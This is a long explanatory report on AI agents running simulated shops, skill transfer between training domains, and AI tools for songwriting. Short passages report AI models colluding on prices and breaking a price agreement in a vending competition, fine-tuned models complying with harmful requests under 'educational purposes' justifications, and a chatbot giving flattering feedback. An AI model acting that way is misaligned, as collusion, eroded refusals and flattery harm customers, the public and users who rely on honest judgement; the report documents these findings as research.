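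Fixed formulas decide what customers buy and which prices suppliers accept, so two runs with the same actions end with the same money. Some details still vary, such as the wording of suppliers' messages, but most of the spread between runs comes from the agent's own decisions. Fan and colleagues ran 18 models five times each, including these eight:

| Model | Average final assets (thousand yuan) | Standard deviation | Bankrupt runs |
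|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,431 | 314 | 0 of 5 |
| Fable 5 | 805 | 188 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 702 | 616 | 2 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 498 | 231 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 416 | 111 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 259 | 111 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 165 | 134 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 1 | 11 | 4 of 5 |

The averages combine one-year runs with very different results. Qwen3.7-Max finished one run with ¥6,290 and another with ¥358,790. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in two of its five runs, both times on day 17, before it had received any revenue. If those two runs ended with almost nothing, the other three must have averaged nearly ¥1.2 million, well above Fable 5's average. An owner who relied on GPT-5.5 because of one good year would be taking a serious risk.

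Some of the cash problems were avoidable. Across all 90 runs, agents had a negative bank balance on 177 mornings, and on 66 of them they could have covered the shortfall by withdrawing money from the platform wallet.

Skill at one part of the business did little to predict overall profit. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at bargaining and lost only 0.12% of its purchasing budget to dishonest suppliers, but it finished with less than a fifth as much money as GPT-5.6 Sol, which lost 18.5%.

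The agents learned little from their own dealings. Fan and colleagues measured this by taking the prices an agent had paid one honest supplier for one product and calculating how far each later price exceeded the lowest so far. They then compared the average excess with the average for the same prices in random order. Paying ¥10, then ¥11, then ¥12 is worse than random, and paying the same prices in reverse is better. Sixteen of the 18 models did worse than random. The simulation lets agents save notes that remain after older history disappears, but only 2.1% of the agents' calls used this feature. Price changes made up 0.66% of calls.

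Qwen3.8-Max-Preview did best on this measure of learning and had the highest profit among the models with published weights. Fan and colleagues include members of the team that makes it, so an independent run would be useful. Their comparison also has no human player or simple rule-based strategy, so the 14-fold growth of GPT-5.6 Sol's capital is hard to judge. In MerchantBench, which has different rules and a much smaller starting sum, the three beginners increased their capital more than 70-fold.

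Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' own simulation, is older and simpler. The agent runs a vending machine for a year, and Epoch AI's *vending bench 2* page gives the score as the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. Fan and colleagues object that because a language model plays the suppliers, prices vary by chance and a persuasive agent can talk them down.

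The two simulations give opposite rankings of the same two models. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did much worse on Vending-Bench than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. On E-Commerce Bench, Opus 4.8 finished with almost twice as much money as Opus 4.7, but each model had only five runs, so the gap could be partly luck.

In another Andon Labs test, three models ran competing vending machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models had also begun to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. A minimum-price agreement between competing American firms would be illegal, so an owner can't judge whether to trust an agent from its final balance alone.

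### Agents in real advertising accounts

None of these tests has one agent handle advertising, email and a website, the combination a small online firm needs. There seems to be no public case yet that names the firm and gives figures an outsider could check. The nearest evidence comes from people who build agents for advertising alone.

Newman (2026), in *Building an AI agent for ad management*, describes three problems from his own work, which are confident mistakes, noisy alerts and conversion lag, the delay between a click and the purchase that follows. This is one practitioner's experience, but conversion lag would affect any agent that checks results daily. Suppose a campaign spends $100 on a day's clicks, which eventually bring five sales, two of them on the same day. The cost per sale is $50 that evening and $20 a week later. An agent with a target of $30 would cut a profitable campaign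 if it acted on the first figure. Noisy alerts affect the supervisor, who may stop reading warnings when most of them are false alarms.

Another practitioner's article, *Building PPC Agents* (PPC stands for pay-per-click advertising), says the hard part is teaching the agent facts specific to an account, such as the client's profit margins and which products the agent must not touch. General knowledge of Google's advertising system doesn't include these facts. An agent that doesn't know the margins can raise sales while lowering profit.

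### What would a convincing trial look like?

A single firm that did well with an agent would prove little, because it might have done well anyway. Comparing this December with last December is better than comparing it with November, but prices, competitors and the product range also change from year to year. The best design would take many similar shops, randomly hand half of them over to agents, and leave the rest with their owners. A third group could use workflow scripts and ordinary bidding tools, since the fixed rule in MerchantBench was surprisingly hard to beat.

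The number of shops depends on how much their profits vary. With the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), each of two groups needs about

n = 16 (s/d)²

shops, where s is the standard deviation and d the difference to detect, both as shares of average profit. In E-Commerce Bench, the standard deviation for Claude Opus 4.8 was 46% of its average final assets. If real profits varied as much, a test for a 20% difference would need about 85 shops per group. Adjusting for each shop's profit in the previous year would reduce that number, perhaps considerably.

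The researchers would also have to log each time a person stepped in, with the reason, the time it took and the likely loss if nobody had acted. Without the log, readers would credit the agent with that person's judgement. For example, someone who stops an illegal onion contract may spend two minutes on it and save the whole month's profit.

To compare an agent's profit with a human owner's, we have to subtract all costs from both, including model charges, refunds, fines, unsold stock and people's time. Suppose a shop makes $8,000 a month under its owner and $9,000 under an agent, before subtracting $300 in model charges and the cost of 25 hours of supervision. At $40 an hour, the agent's profit falls to $7,700, so the agent appears to make $300 less than the owner. But if the owner used to spend 40 hours a month on the same work, the owner's profit was $6,400 after counting that time at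 the same rate, and the agent makes $1,300 more.

The trial should last long enough for returns, repeat purchases and at least one change of season to affect the accounts. Its customers should be free to haggle, complain and lie, as Anthropic's staff did. The researchers should publish every shop's result, including the bankruptcies, because an owner with only one shop can't rely on the average.

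## Does skill learned in one domain carry over to another?

An agent that runs a shop has to calculate prices, write to customers and plan ahead. If practice at one of these tasks improved the others, a developer could train the agent on the easiest one and would then need less training for the rest.

Measuring this takes two scores on the same test. Transfer from domain A to domain B is

T(A→B) = (score on B after training on A and B) − (score on B after the same training on B alone).

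Suppose a model trains on a chemistry course and then scores 60% on a chemistry test. A copy trains on mathematics as well as the same chemistry course. If the copy scores 66%, the transfer from mathematics to chemistry is +6 points. If it scores 55%, the transfer is −5 points, perhaps because the mathematics training overwrote something the model needs for chemistry.

Most experiments train a model only on domain A and compare its scores on domain B before and after. This shows whether training on A can replace training on B, but not whether it helps a model that is also trained on B.

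A general model's good results in many fields don't show that skill transfers between them, because its training data covered nearly all of those fields. A direct test would require training two large models from scratch, one without any mathematics, which is very expensive. Researchers usually vary only a short final stage of training instead, so a model trained "only on mathematics" in such an experiment has already been trained on plenty of code and science.

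### How far do people's skills carry over?

Psychologists have studied transfer for more than a century, with mostly disappointing results. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles, and found that the improvement carried over only weakly and unevenly to other shapes and sizes. Much later, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet pooled trials in which children took chess or music lessons. On average the lessons seemed to bring modest gains in other school subjects, but the gains shrank towards zero in better-controlled trials, where the comparison group also took up a new activity. Any new activity can raise test scores for a while, because it brings attention and excitement.

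People often fail to transfer a solution they have just read about. In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) recounts experiments by Gick and Holyoak from 1980. Participants first read about a general who splits his army into small groups because a large force would set off the mines on the roads to a fortress. They then had to work out how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also kill healthy tissue. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different sides, so that they add up only at the tumour. In one experiment, only 3 of 15 people found the solution when nobody told them that the story was relevant. In another experiment, everyone solved the problem when the researchers told them to use the story.

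People can see that two problems are similar and still struggle to apply the solution from one to the other. Novick and Holyoak taught students to solve a gardening problem using the least common multiple, then gave them problems with the same structure about a band and packets of cookies. Even students who were told exactly which numbers matched succeeded only 50–68% of the time.

### Does training in mathematics help elsewhere?

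Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, which often come from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) applied both methods to Qwen3-14B-Base, using only mathematics questions. For the supervised version shown here, the solutions included the stronger model's full reasoning.

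| Test | Before | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

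Both versions improved at science and planning. The supervised version got worse at programming and much worse at following instructions, while the reinforcement version improved or held steady on every test in the table.

Huan and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' word choices. When they asked for a resignation email, the preferences of the version trained with reinforcement learning differed from the original model's at only 14 tokens. The supervised version's differed at 158, including words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which belong in a long solution to a mathematics problem. This makes sense because reinforcement learning strengthens text the model could already write, while supervised training moves the model towards another model's style.

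The study also summarises transfer in one index, the average relative gain on other tests divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. This index is easy to misread. The reinforcement version's rise from 10.7% to 65.4% on the planning test counts as a relative gain of 511%, which dominates the result. Without that test, its index for other reasoning would fall from about 80% to about 15%. A small gain in mathematics also inflates the index. A version that learned from short solutions improved its average mathematics score only from 27.7% to 32.3%, yet its index was 741%.

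### Longer training changes the result

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, repeated the supervised experiment with Qwen3-14B-Base and about 20,000 mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, they found the same disappointing transfer. When they extended training to eight passes, scores in other fields often fell at first, then recovered and rose above their starting point. Scores rose from 37.5% before training to 55.1% in programming, from 44.1% to 63.3% in science and from 64.2% to 68.9% in following instructions.

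Repeating problems improved transfer more than adding new ones. With the same number of training steps and batch size, a model trained on eight passes through 2,500 problems scored 59.9% in science, compared with 46.8% after one pass through 20,000. An experimenter who stopped after one pass would have concluded that skills learned through supervised training hardly transfer.

Longer training didn't always help. Training on short human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same problems lowered the programming score from 37.5% to 20.4%. Model size also mattered. A 1.7-billion-parameter version given the same training as the 14-billion-parameter model improved little or got worse on every test, and its answers stayed long without becoming more accurate.

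Ren and colleagues trained the 14B model on 20,000 solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The solutions included all the false starts and checks. The model's score rose from 14.7% to 41.7% in competition mathematics, from 44.1% to 53.0% in science and from 37.5% to 43.8% in programming. Countdown teaches no chemistry or programming language, so the model must have learned something more general, such as the habit of trying an approach, checking it and going back. Training on the original mathematics problems with only the tidy final solutions raised the competition mathematics score to just 17.0%.

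But the same game barely improved the mathematics scores of InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model that started with weaker reasoning scores. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 school competition problems, rose from 53.7% to 54.5%. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough knowledge of a field before it can use a general procedure there.

Training on long mathematics solutions also made the models more likely to answer harmful requests. The 14B model gave justifications such as "for educational purposes" in 6.3% of its responses to these requests before training and 67.3% after. When the training data contained only the final solutions, the figure was 31.0%. Persisting through obstacles is useful in mathematics, but in these responses the model persisted past its own refusal.

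These results weaken the popular claim that supervised fine-tuning memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. In Ren and colleagues' comparison, supervised training did better than reinforcement learning on all five reasoning tests, though the two didn't use equal amounts of computing. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that, with suitable data, supervised training can match or beat reinforcement learning. For models that also process images, *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found differences of generally less than 2% on visual tests that don't require reasoning. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) concludes that reinforcement learning mainly restores abilities the model had lost late in supervised training. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), reports that combining the two methods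 helps under some conditions but not all.

### Code, questions and creative writing

In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train four copies of a small Qwen model, each in a different domain, then tested every copy in all four domains. The table shows how each copy's scores changed, in points, from those of the untrained model.

| Training | Mathematics | Code | Question answering | Creative writing |
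|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +23.7 | +5.1 | +0.1 | −1.1 |
| Code | +16.4 | +23.1 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Question answering | +12.1 | +2.5 | +2.7 | −0.7 |
| Creative writing | −3.4 | −1.4 | −0.1 | +3.8 |

Training on code improved mathematics scores about three times as much as training on mathematics improved code scores. Writing gained nothing from training in the other domains, and training on writing slightly lowered the scores in mathematics and code. Each row comes from a single training run and an AI model graded the writing, so changes of a point or so could be due to chance. Creative writing is also a broad category, and the experiment doesn't measure transfer between arts, such as from literary style to song lyrics.

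Even the large benefit from code disappears by the stricter measure. A model trained on code and then mathematics scored 66.5 in mathematics, while a model trained on mathematics alone scored 66.8. Training on code could replace much of the training in mathematics, but it did not improve the score of a model that was then trained on mathematics.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found much the same with mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. They trained a model in one domain and then in another, for all 12 ordered pairs, and compared each result with training in the second domain alone. The earlier training changed the score by between −7.6 and +2.5 points, averaging about −1.2. The largest gain, from training in mathematics before science, is small enough to be due to chance, because the science test has only a few hundred questions.

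The order of training mattered more than the choice of subjects. The science score was 38.3% after science training alone, 40.8% when mathematics came first and 25.4% when mathematics came last. Ding and colleagues found that such a loss can be easy to reverse. Their model's mathematics score fell from 66.5 to 57.7 during later training in question answering and writing, but a short refresher in mathematics brought it back to 66.0 with little effect on the other domains.

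They also found a likely reason why some domains interfere and others don't. Mathematics and question answering shared many of their most active neurons, with an overlap of 0.515 on a scale from 0 to 1, while writing's overlap with any other domain was below 0.3. A shared neuron can help if training in both domains pushes it in the same direction, and harm if it doesn't. Training on code and mathematics mostly pushed shared neurons in the same direction.

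Training on several domains together instead of one after another can avoid some of the losses. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on a mix of mathematics, science and logic, it scored 95.4% on logic, compared with 88.1% for a model trained on logic alone. This would be the strongest case of positive transfer in their study, but the logic-only model had reached 97.7% when tested during training, so the gain may depend on how they ran the final test.

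### Is the model learning or remembering?

Conversation is surprisingly good training for mathematics. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each. They trained one copy on competition problems, rewarding each correct final answer, and another on open-ended chat, with a separate model scoring its replies.

The chat version scored 79.2% on MATH500 and the mathematics version 79.8%, both up from 71.6%. On one programming test, both scored about 82–83%. Mathematics training carried over only partly to conversation. It raised the score on a test of open-ended conversation from 4.3% to 29.9%, while chat training raised it to 61.2%. The scoring model may explain part of this asymmetry, since a model that judges replies well probably also rewards correct reasoning, while a program that checks final answers gives no credit for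 a clear explanation.

If training on chat improves a model's mathematics as much as training on mathematics does, the training may be bringing out skill the model already had. Yang and colleagues favour this explanation. In their study, training in any of the four domains raised the MATH500 score by 18 to 26 points, whereas logic training raised the logic score by 77 points and other training raised it by only 4 to 13. They suggest that the model's original training included a great deal of mathematics but few logic puzzles of this kind.

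Yang and colleagues measured about 40% on MATH500 before training, but Yin and colleagues measured 71.6% for the same untrained model. The two teams must have prompted or graded it differently, so many of those 18 to 26 points may come from the model learning to answer in the form the grader expects. The very low planning score in Huan and colleagues' table, 10.7% before training, may have a similar cause.

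Format can't explain all of the improvement, though. Yin and colleagues sorted the errors on MATH500 and found that only 1.8% of the untrained model's answers had correct reasoning in the wrong format. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20% in both the mathematics and chat versions. The researchers also gave the models up to 32 attempts at each of 90 harder problems. The untrained model was still behind at 32 attempts, but it should have caught up if training had only made the model more consistent at giving answers it could already find.

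Training on logic puzzles can help a model with mathematics. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that it brought a base model to 68.4% on MATH500, close to the 69.0% of the version its developer had trained to follow instructions. In the same study, training on code helped the instruction-trained version with other reasoning but sometimes held back the base model.

### One factor behind many scores

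Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Researchers can use factor analysis, a method from intelligence testing, to look for a few hidden variables that could account for these correlations. If one variable accounts for most of the correlations, it is called the general factor.

The meaning of such a factor has been in dispute since the early twentieth century. Charles Spearman took the correlations among people's test scores as evidence of one general ability. Godfrey Thomson replied that they would also appear if each test drew on many small, independent abilities and any two tests had some of these in common. Dhar and colleagues side with the sceptics. They use the term "realism" for the assumption that a hidden trait explains performance, and write it as

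score on task t = g_t(I),

where I is a list of numbers that describes the model and g_t converts the list into a score. With a long enough list, this fits any results at all, since the list could simply contain the model's score on every task. The assumption only becomes informative if a short list is enough, ideally a single number.

A single factor that explains models' scores across domains could just reflect their size, rather than skill carrying over from one domain to another. Suppose a small, a medium and a large model answer 20%, 40% and 60% of the questions in a chess test, and 30%, 50% and 70% in an arithmetic test. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, and one factor explains all the differences between the models. But the models could have got the same scores by learning chess only from chess and arithmetic only from arithmetic, with the larger models training on more of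 both.

Real data are less tidy, but scale still makes benchmark scores correlate. If scale explains 80% of the variation in scores on each of two benchmarks and the rest is independent, the correlation between them is 0.8, but it would be zero among models of equal scale. Shared training data can have the same effect, because companies tend to collect the same textbooks, code and exam questions, and those that collect more usually collect more of everything.

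Experiments that change one model at a time avoid this problem, and they show that abilities don't always rise and fall together. Yin and colleagues' eight versions of one model, all trained with the same number of prompts, scored between 77.6% and 81.0% on MATH500, but between 29.9% and 61.2% on the conversation test. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, supervised training quadrupled one mathematics score while the score for following instructions fell by more than a third. A general factor can still help a buyer guess how a new model will do on a familiar kind of test, but a developer can't use it to predict how another month of mathematics training will affect the model's work on customer emails.

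### More with less, or more with more?

Researchers also disagree about whether transfer is part of what intelligence is. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) distinguishes capability from intelligence. A calculator has some capabilities far beyond ours, but it can't adapt its method for square roots to a new kind of problem. An intelligent system does "more with less" by finding a compact idea and reusing it with small changes. The paper's example is the inverse-square law, by which an effect falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. Physicists apply it to gravity, electric charge and sound.

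Krakauer and colleagues argue that language models may only do "more with more", adding one ability after another from vast amounts of data. High scores don't rule this out, because a large collection of separate tricks could also produce them. The researchers want evidence from inside the network that it has formed a simpler description of its subject and uses it. They consider a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal picture of the board. They find this suggestive but incomplete, because later work described the picture as a large "bag of heuristics" and there was only weak evidence that the model used it to choose moves.

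People can also learn quickly from an explanation. In one experiment, monkeys and humans learned which pairs of symbols belonged together in two different contexts. The monkeys needed long trial and error, while a spoken instruction produced the same pattern of brain activity in people within minutes.

Kilov replies that this standard would exclude most human thought. Besides the tumour experiments, he cites studies of experts whose skill stopped at the edge of their field or even inside it:

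- Radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture.
- Neurologists did poorly when they had to diagnose heart patients.
- Chess masters lost most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces stood at random.
- Expert accountants had more trouble than novices in applying a new tax law that replaced an old one.

In Kilov's account, an expert who seems flexible has usually met so many cases that few are really new. He proposes that an "archipelago of experts", millions of specialised modules with little in common, would count as general intelligence. He accepts that discoveries such as the inverse-square law are real examples of one simple rule covering many cases, but he suspects that a scientist who makes several may have been lucky. He writes that if 10,000 people each toss a coin 20 times, about ten will get 15 or more heads by chance. The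 correct number is about 200, which strengthens his argument.

Whether the archipelago counts as intelligence is partly a matter of definition, and Kilov offers no experiments on AI systems. His evidence about people is also more mixed than his conclusion. In one experiment, a single hint raised the share of people who solved the tumour problem from a small minority to everyone, so people could apply the idea once they knew it was relevant. A hint would not help an archipelago without shared representations, because it would have no idea to apply.

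The Countdown experiment partly supports both views. A small set of habits from a number game improved performance in mathematics, science and programming, which is a modest example of doing more with less. But the habits did little for the model that was weaker in those subjects. Kilov similarly argues that people need knowledge of a field before an analogy can help them there.

The dispute matters to anyone who wants to use one system for many jobs. A system built from separate modules can cover as many jobs as its builders are willing to add, but each new job needs a new module. In the hiking-app launch, someone would also have had to connect the search report to the welcome email. To tell the two designs apart, a researcher could give a system a series of new domains that share a structure but not their content, and count the examples it needs in each. If the count falls from one domain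 to the next, the system is reusing something it learned earlier, whereas a level count means it is learning each domain separately.

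## Can a general model carry craft from other fields into songwriting?

Writing song lyrics takes some of the same skills as writing poems, short stories and advertising slogans, so a general model could in principle reuse what it learned from them. But a lyric also has to fit a tune, and ordinary text contains little information about how a tune sounds.

### The parts of a song

Yoshida, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CoLyricist*, interviewed ten experienced hobby lyricists and found that their methods shared four stages: choosing a theme, collecting words and phrases, drafting the lyrics and fitting the draft to the melody. Fitting was one of the hardest stages, because the syllables have to match the notes while the words keep their meaning and rhymes. A song also needs a hook (a short, memorable phrase or tune), chords and a singer.

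| Part | Where else a writer could learn it | What it needs from music |
|---|---|---|
| Theme and story | Fiction | A chorus that makes sense after every verse |
| Economy of words | Poetry, advertising copy | Lines short enough for the tune |
| Rhyme | Poetry | Vowels that still match when sung |
| Stress and beat | Poetry with a regular metre | The accents and pauses of the melody |
| Hook | Advertising slogans | A tune that sticks with the words |
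| Contrast between sections | Fiction, drama | Changes in pitch, rhythm and loudness |
| Melody and harmony | Very little | Nearly everything |
| Performance | Acting, reading aloud | Control of pitch, timing and tone |

### Two lines and four beats

Take the opening of an invented song:

> I left the porch light on for you.
> Moths believed it, and I did too.

The word "believed" in the couplet implies that the visitor stayed away. A novelist or poet could have taught a songwriter to leave that unstated. The second line also has a fault that shows only when someone sings it.

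Suppose the tune gives each line eight notes of equal length, with the first note just before the bar. In the table, bold type marks the syllables a speaker would stress, and "&" marks the half-beats.

| | & | 1 | & | 2 | & | 3 | & | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | I | **left** | the | **porch** | light | **on** | for | **you** |
| Line 2, draft | **Moths** | be- | **lieved** | it | and | **I** | did | **too** |
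| Line 2, repaired | The | **moths** | be- | **lieved** | it | **I** | did | **too** |

In the draft, "moths" and "-lieved" miss the beat, so the singer has to stress the wrong syllable and sing "BE-lieved". Adding "The" and dropping "and" puts all four stresses on a beat and keeps the tune, rhyme and number of syllables the same.

The repair works only for this tune. If the melody started on beat 1, all four stresses in the repaired line would fall between beats. Pauses matter too. *MultiVerse* (2026), a paper on a lyric-writing tool, gives the example of "misleading list", which can sound like "miss Lee, dean list" if the melody pauses in the middle. The rule about stress is only a tendency. *Relationships between Keywords and Strong Beats in Lyrical Music* (2024) cites research in which strong beats matched a line's keywords more closely than they matched its stressed syllables.

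A language model could make this repair if somebody described the rhythm in words. But even rhyme, which is abundant in poetry, is hard to learn from spelling alone. *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition* (2026) tested three language models on finding rhymes in poems in seven languages, and all did much worse than a specialised program. The models sometimes mistook a ballad, in which only every second line rhymes, for rhyming couplets. In *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026), fewer than 4% of a model's attempts at Greek rhyme were valid, but the share rose to 73.1% when the researchers added a program that applies pronunciation rules.

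Larger models don't clearly rhyme better either. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) found that larger models use more distinct rhyming words, but that these words don't consistently make up a larger share of their vocabulary. The share was 16.3% for the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and 14.5% for the 32-billion version.

### From a prompt to a recording

Song generators such as Suno turn a description of the style, with or without lyrics, into a finished recording. *YuE* (2025) calls the closed commercial systems black boxes, so open research systems are the best public guide to how they might work.

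*SongGen* (2025) works much like a language model. A codec, a program that compresses audio, converts recordings into sequences of tokens. The model learns to predict each token from the earlier ones, the lyrics and a description of the song. To make a song, it predicts the tokens in order, and the codec turns them into sound. *LeVo* (2025) also predicts separate tokens for the voice and the accompaniment.

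*DiffRhythm* (2025) uses diffusion instead. It starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a whole song remains, up to 4 minutes and 45 seconds long. It also needed a way to match each sentence to the right stretch of singing, because words that sit close together on the page are spread thinly through a song.

Other systems combine the two methods. *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026) describes ACE-Step 1.5, in which a language model writes a structured plan and a diffusion model then produces the audio. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) explains that in a system of this type, the description supplies the genre, instruments, mood and production style, while the lyrics supply the sounds of the words, cues for the voice and the order of the sections. The second stage also receives the original text, because details can get lost in the plan.

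A generator therefore learns from recordings how words fit beats, but it doesn't always succeed. In *BARS* (2026), 40 listeners rated generated and real rap clips without knowing which were which, and they scored the real clips significantly higher for rhythmic flow. The generator was at a disadvantage because it had to fit lyrics to beats that weren't written for them, but someone who brings finished words to a new beat has to do the same.

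When someone writes lyrics with a chatbot and pastes them into Suno, the tools produce the words and the sound, but the person supplies the judgement that connects them. The person tells the chatbot what kind of song the lyrics are for, removes its comments, labels the verses and chorus, writes a style description and picks the best of several recordings. If the singer stresses the first syllable of "believed", the person has to notice, decide whether to change the words or the tune, and explain the problem to a chatbot that has only the text.

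This division of labour is common enough that researchers have copied it. *AI-Generated Song Detection via Lyrics Transcripts* (2025) fed Suno lyrics from three language models, along with a genre, to build a collection of fully artificial songs. An agent with access to both tools could transfer the lyrics itself, but it would also need some way to judge the recordings.

### How good are the words?

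Most evaluations of generated songs don't grade how well the lyrics are written. *YuE2* (2026) collected 3,602 expert judgements on six criteria, including vocals, accompaniment and how well a song fits the request, but did not score the quality of the lyrics separately. Music professionals who rated songs for *SongCraft* (2026) did score lyrics, but only on how accurately the voice sang the given words, so badly written lyrics could still get full marks.

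Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SongSage*, compared lyrics directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B further on a mixture of texts that included 1.8 million song lyrics, then on a large set of lyric and playlist tasks. In 110 questionnaires, people chose the best lyrics from five models:

| Model | Continuing a lyric | Writing from keywords |
|---|---|---|
| SongSage | 42.1% | 33.4% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 23.5% |
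| GLM4-9B | 17.8% | 14.7% |
| Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 16.0% |

A small model with extra training on songs did better than much broader ones, which suggests that practice at the task itself matters a lot. But the comparison included no human lyrics, all the other models are now old, and the results combine the votes of students with those of more than 30 music professionals. The extra training also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 74.2% to 64.5%.

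Asking people to tell generated lyrics from human ones is a weaker test. *Phun-Bench* (2026) cites research that found people have difficulty doing this, but they already had difficulty in some genres in 2020. The Next Web's *This AI wrote such emo lyrics* (2020) reports that people struggled to spot artificial pop and country lyrics, and that only about 36% recognised an artificial rap. That rap opens with "In the city at night, wild stars appear", so a lyric can pass this test without being especially good.

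Listening tests have a different problem, because the sound influences the verdict. In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) played 308 listeners pairs of songs, one from Suno and one by an independent artist. Those who picked one song as artificial were right 53% of the time when the pairs were random, no better than guessing, 66% when the two songs were similar, and 75% when the similar songs had lyrics. Many of their comments were about the voices, so the 75% figure doesn't show that they identified the artificial songs by their words.

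In *Melody or Machine* (2025), untrained listeners ranked songs from the generators Riffusion and Udio above human ones. Under the usual formula for such rankings, Riffusion's lead means its songs would win about 60% of comparisons. The listeners mainly judged clarity, realism and sound quality, and only sometimes considered the lyrics.

Poetry has better tests. In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), five literature majors ranked 40 sets of three poems by how natural they seemed. Each set had one human poem, one that GPT-5.2 wrote from an ordinary prompt and one that it wrote with guidance on form. A poem got two points for first place and one for second, and the average totals were 48.8 for the human poems, 45.0 for the guided ones and 26.2 for the ordinary ones. The gap between the human and guided poems could be due to chance.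 Even a recent model may therefore need someone to tell it what good form is. However, a poem that seems natural isn't necessarily good, and none of these poems had to fit a melody.

### Songwriters at work

*Musical Mirrors* (Xiao, 2026) describes using ChatGPT while writing 16 pieces of music, in conversations totalling 5,966 messages. Xiao wrote all the words and music, partly because the model couldn't reliably fit words to a particular melody. While setting a text to Ravel's *Ondine*, Xiao told the model to stop making suggestions because they didn't match the rhythm.

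The model was more useful for feedback on drafts. In one four-hour session, Xiao sent it more than thirty versions of a lyric and got back a description of each change's effect. When "an endless maze" became "your endless maze", the feedback was that the song now addressed someone directly. But the feedback tended to be flattering, and Xiao had to repeat the same instructions in each new conversation. This is one person's account, and the models changed several times during the period it covers.

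*CoLyricist*, the tool that Yoshida and colleagues built after their interviews, helps with three of the four stages. Eight experienced lyricists and eight beginners used it to write words for a given melody. Experts judged the two groups' lyrics to be of similar quality, and the beginners especially liked the automatic fitting of words to the melody. Because both groups used the tool, the study doesn't show how well either would have written without it. *REFFLY* (2024), a model built specifically for this kind of fitting, revises a plain draft to make it singable to a given melody, with the important words on prominent notes.

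Professional songwriters have published less. *Reshaping the songwriting process with AI*, whose lead author is a professional writer and producer of popular music, reports that AI tools can help at various stages, but that people need to curate and correct the output.

### Can language models read music?

A language model can write a tune in ABC notation, which represents music as plain text. Letters stand for notes and numbers for their lengths, so "G2" is a G that lasts twice the standard length. *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?* (2026) points out that models produce this notation token by token, as they do code or prose. They can also make syntax errors in it, as they can in code. For example, writing "L:8" in the header instead of "L:1/8" makes the tune unreadable to the checking program.

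Writing a good tune takes more than correct notation. *Can LLMs understand LilyPond?* (2026) reports that models consistently do better on benchmarks at recognising musical facts than at reasoning with them. SongSage, for example, scored 59.1% on questions of musical knowledge and 37.8% on musical reasoning, where guessing would give 25%.

Specialised systems learn the connection between words and notes from examples that pair the two, and poems and novels contain no such pairs. The model in *Aligning Language Models for Lyric-to-Melody Generation with Rule-Based Musical Constraints* (2026) trained on about 1.3 million sentences of lyrics with their melodies.

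### What literary prose suggests

The best blind comparison of expert and machine writing so far concerns prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) hired 28 writers from leading American MFA programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and sample passages. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages the task was based on.

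The 28 writers and 516 other college-educated readers compared pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model. They didn't know which was which, and the writers never judged their own work. The table shows how often the two groups chose the model's passage.

| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
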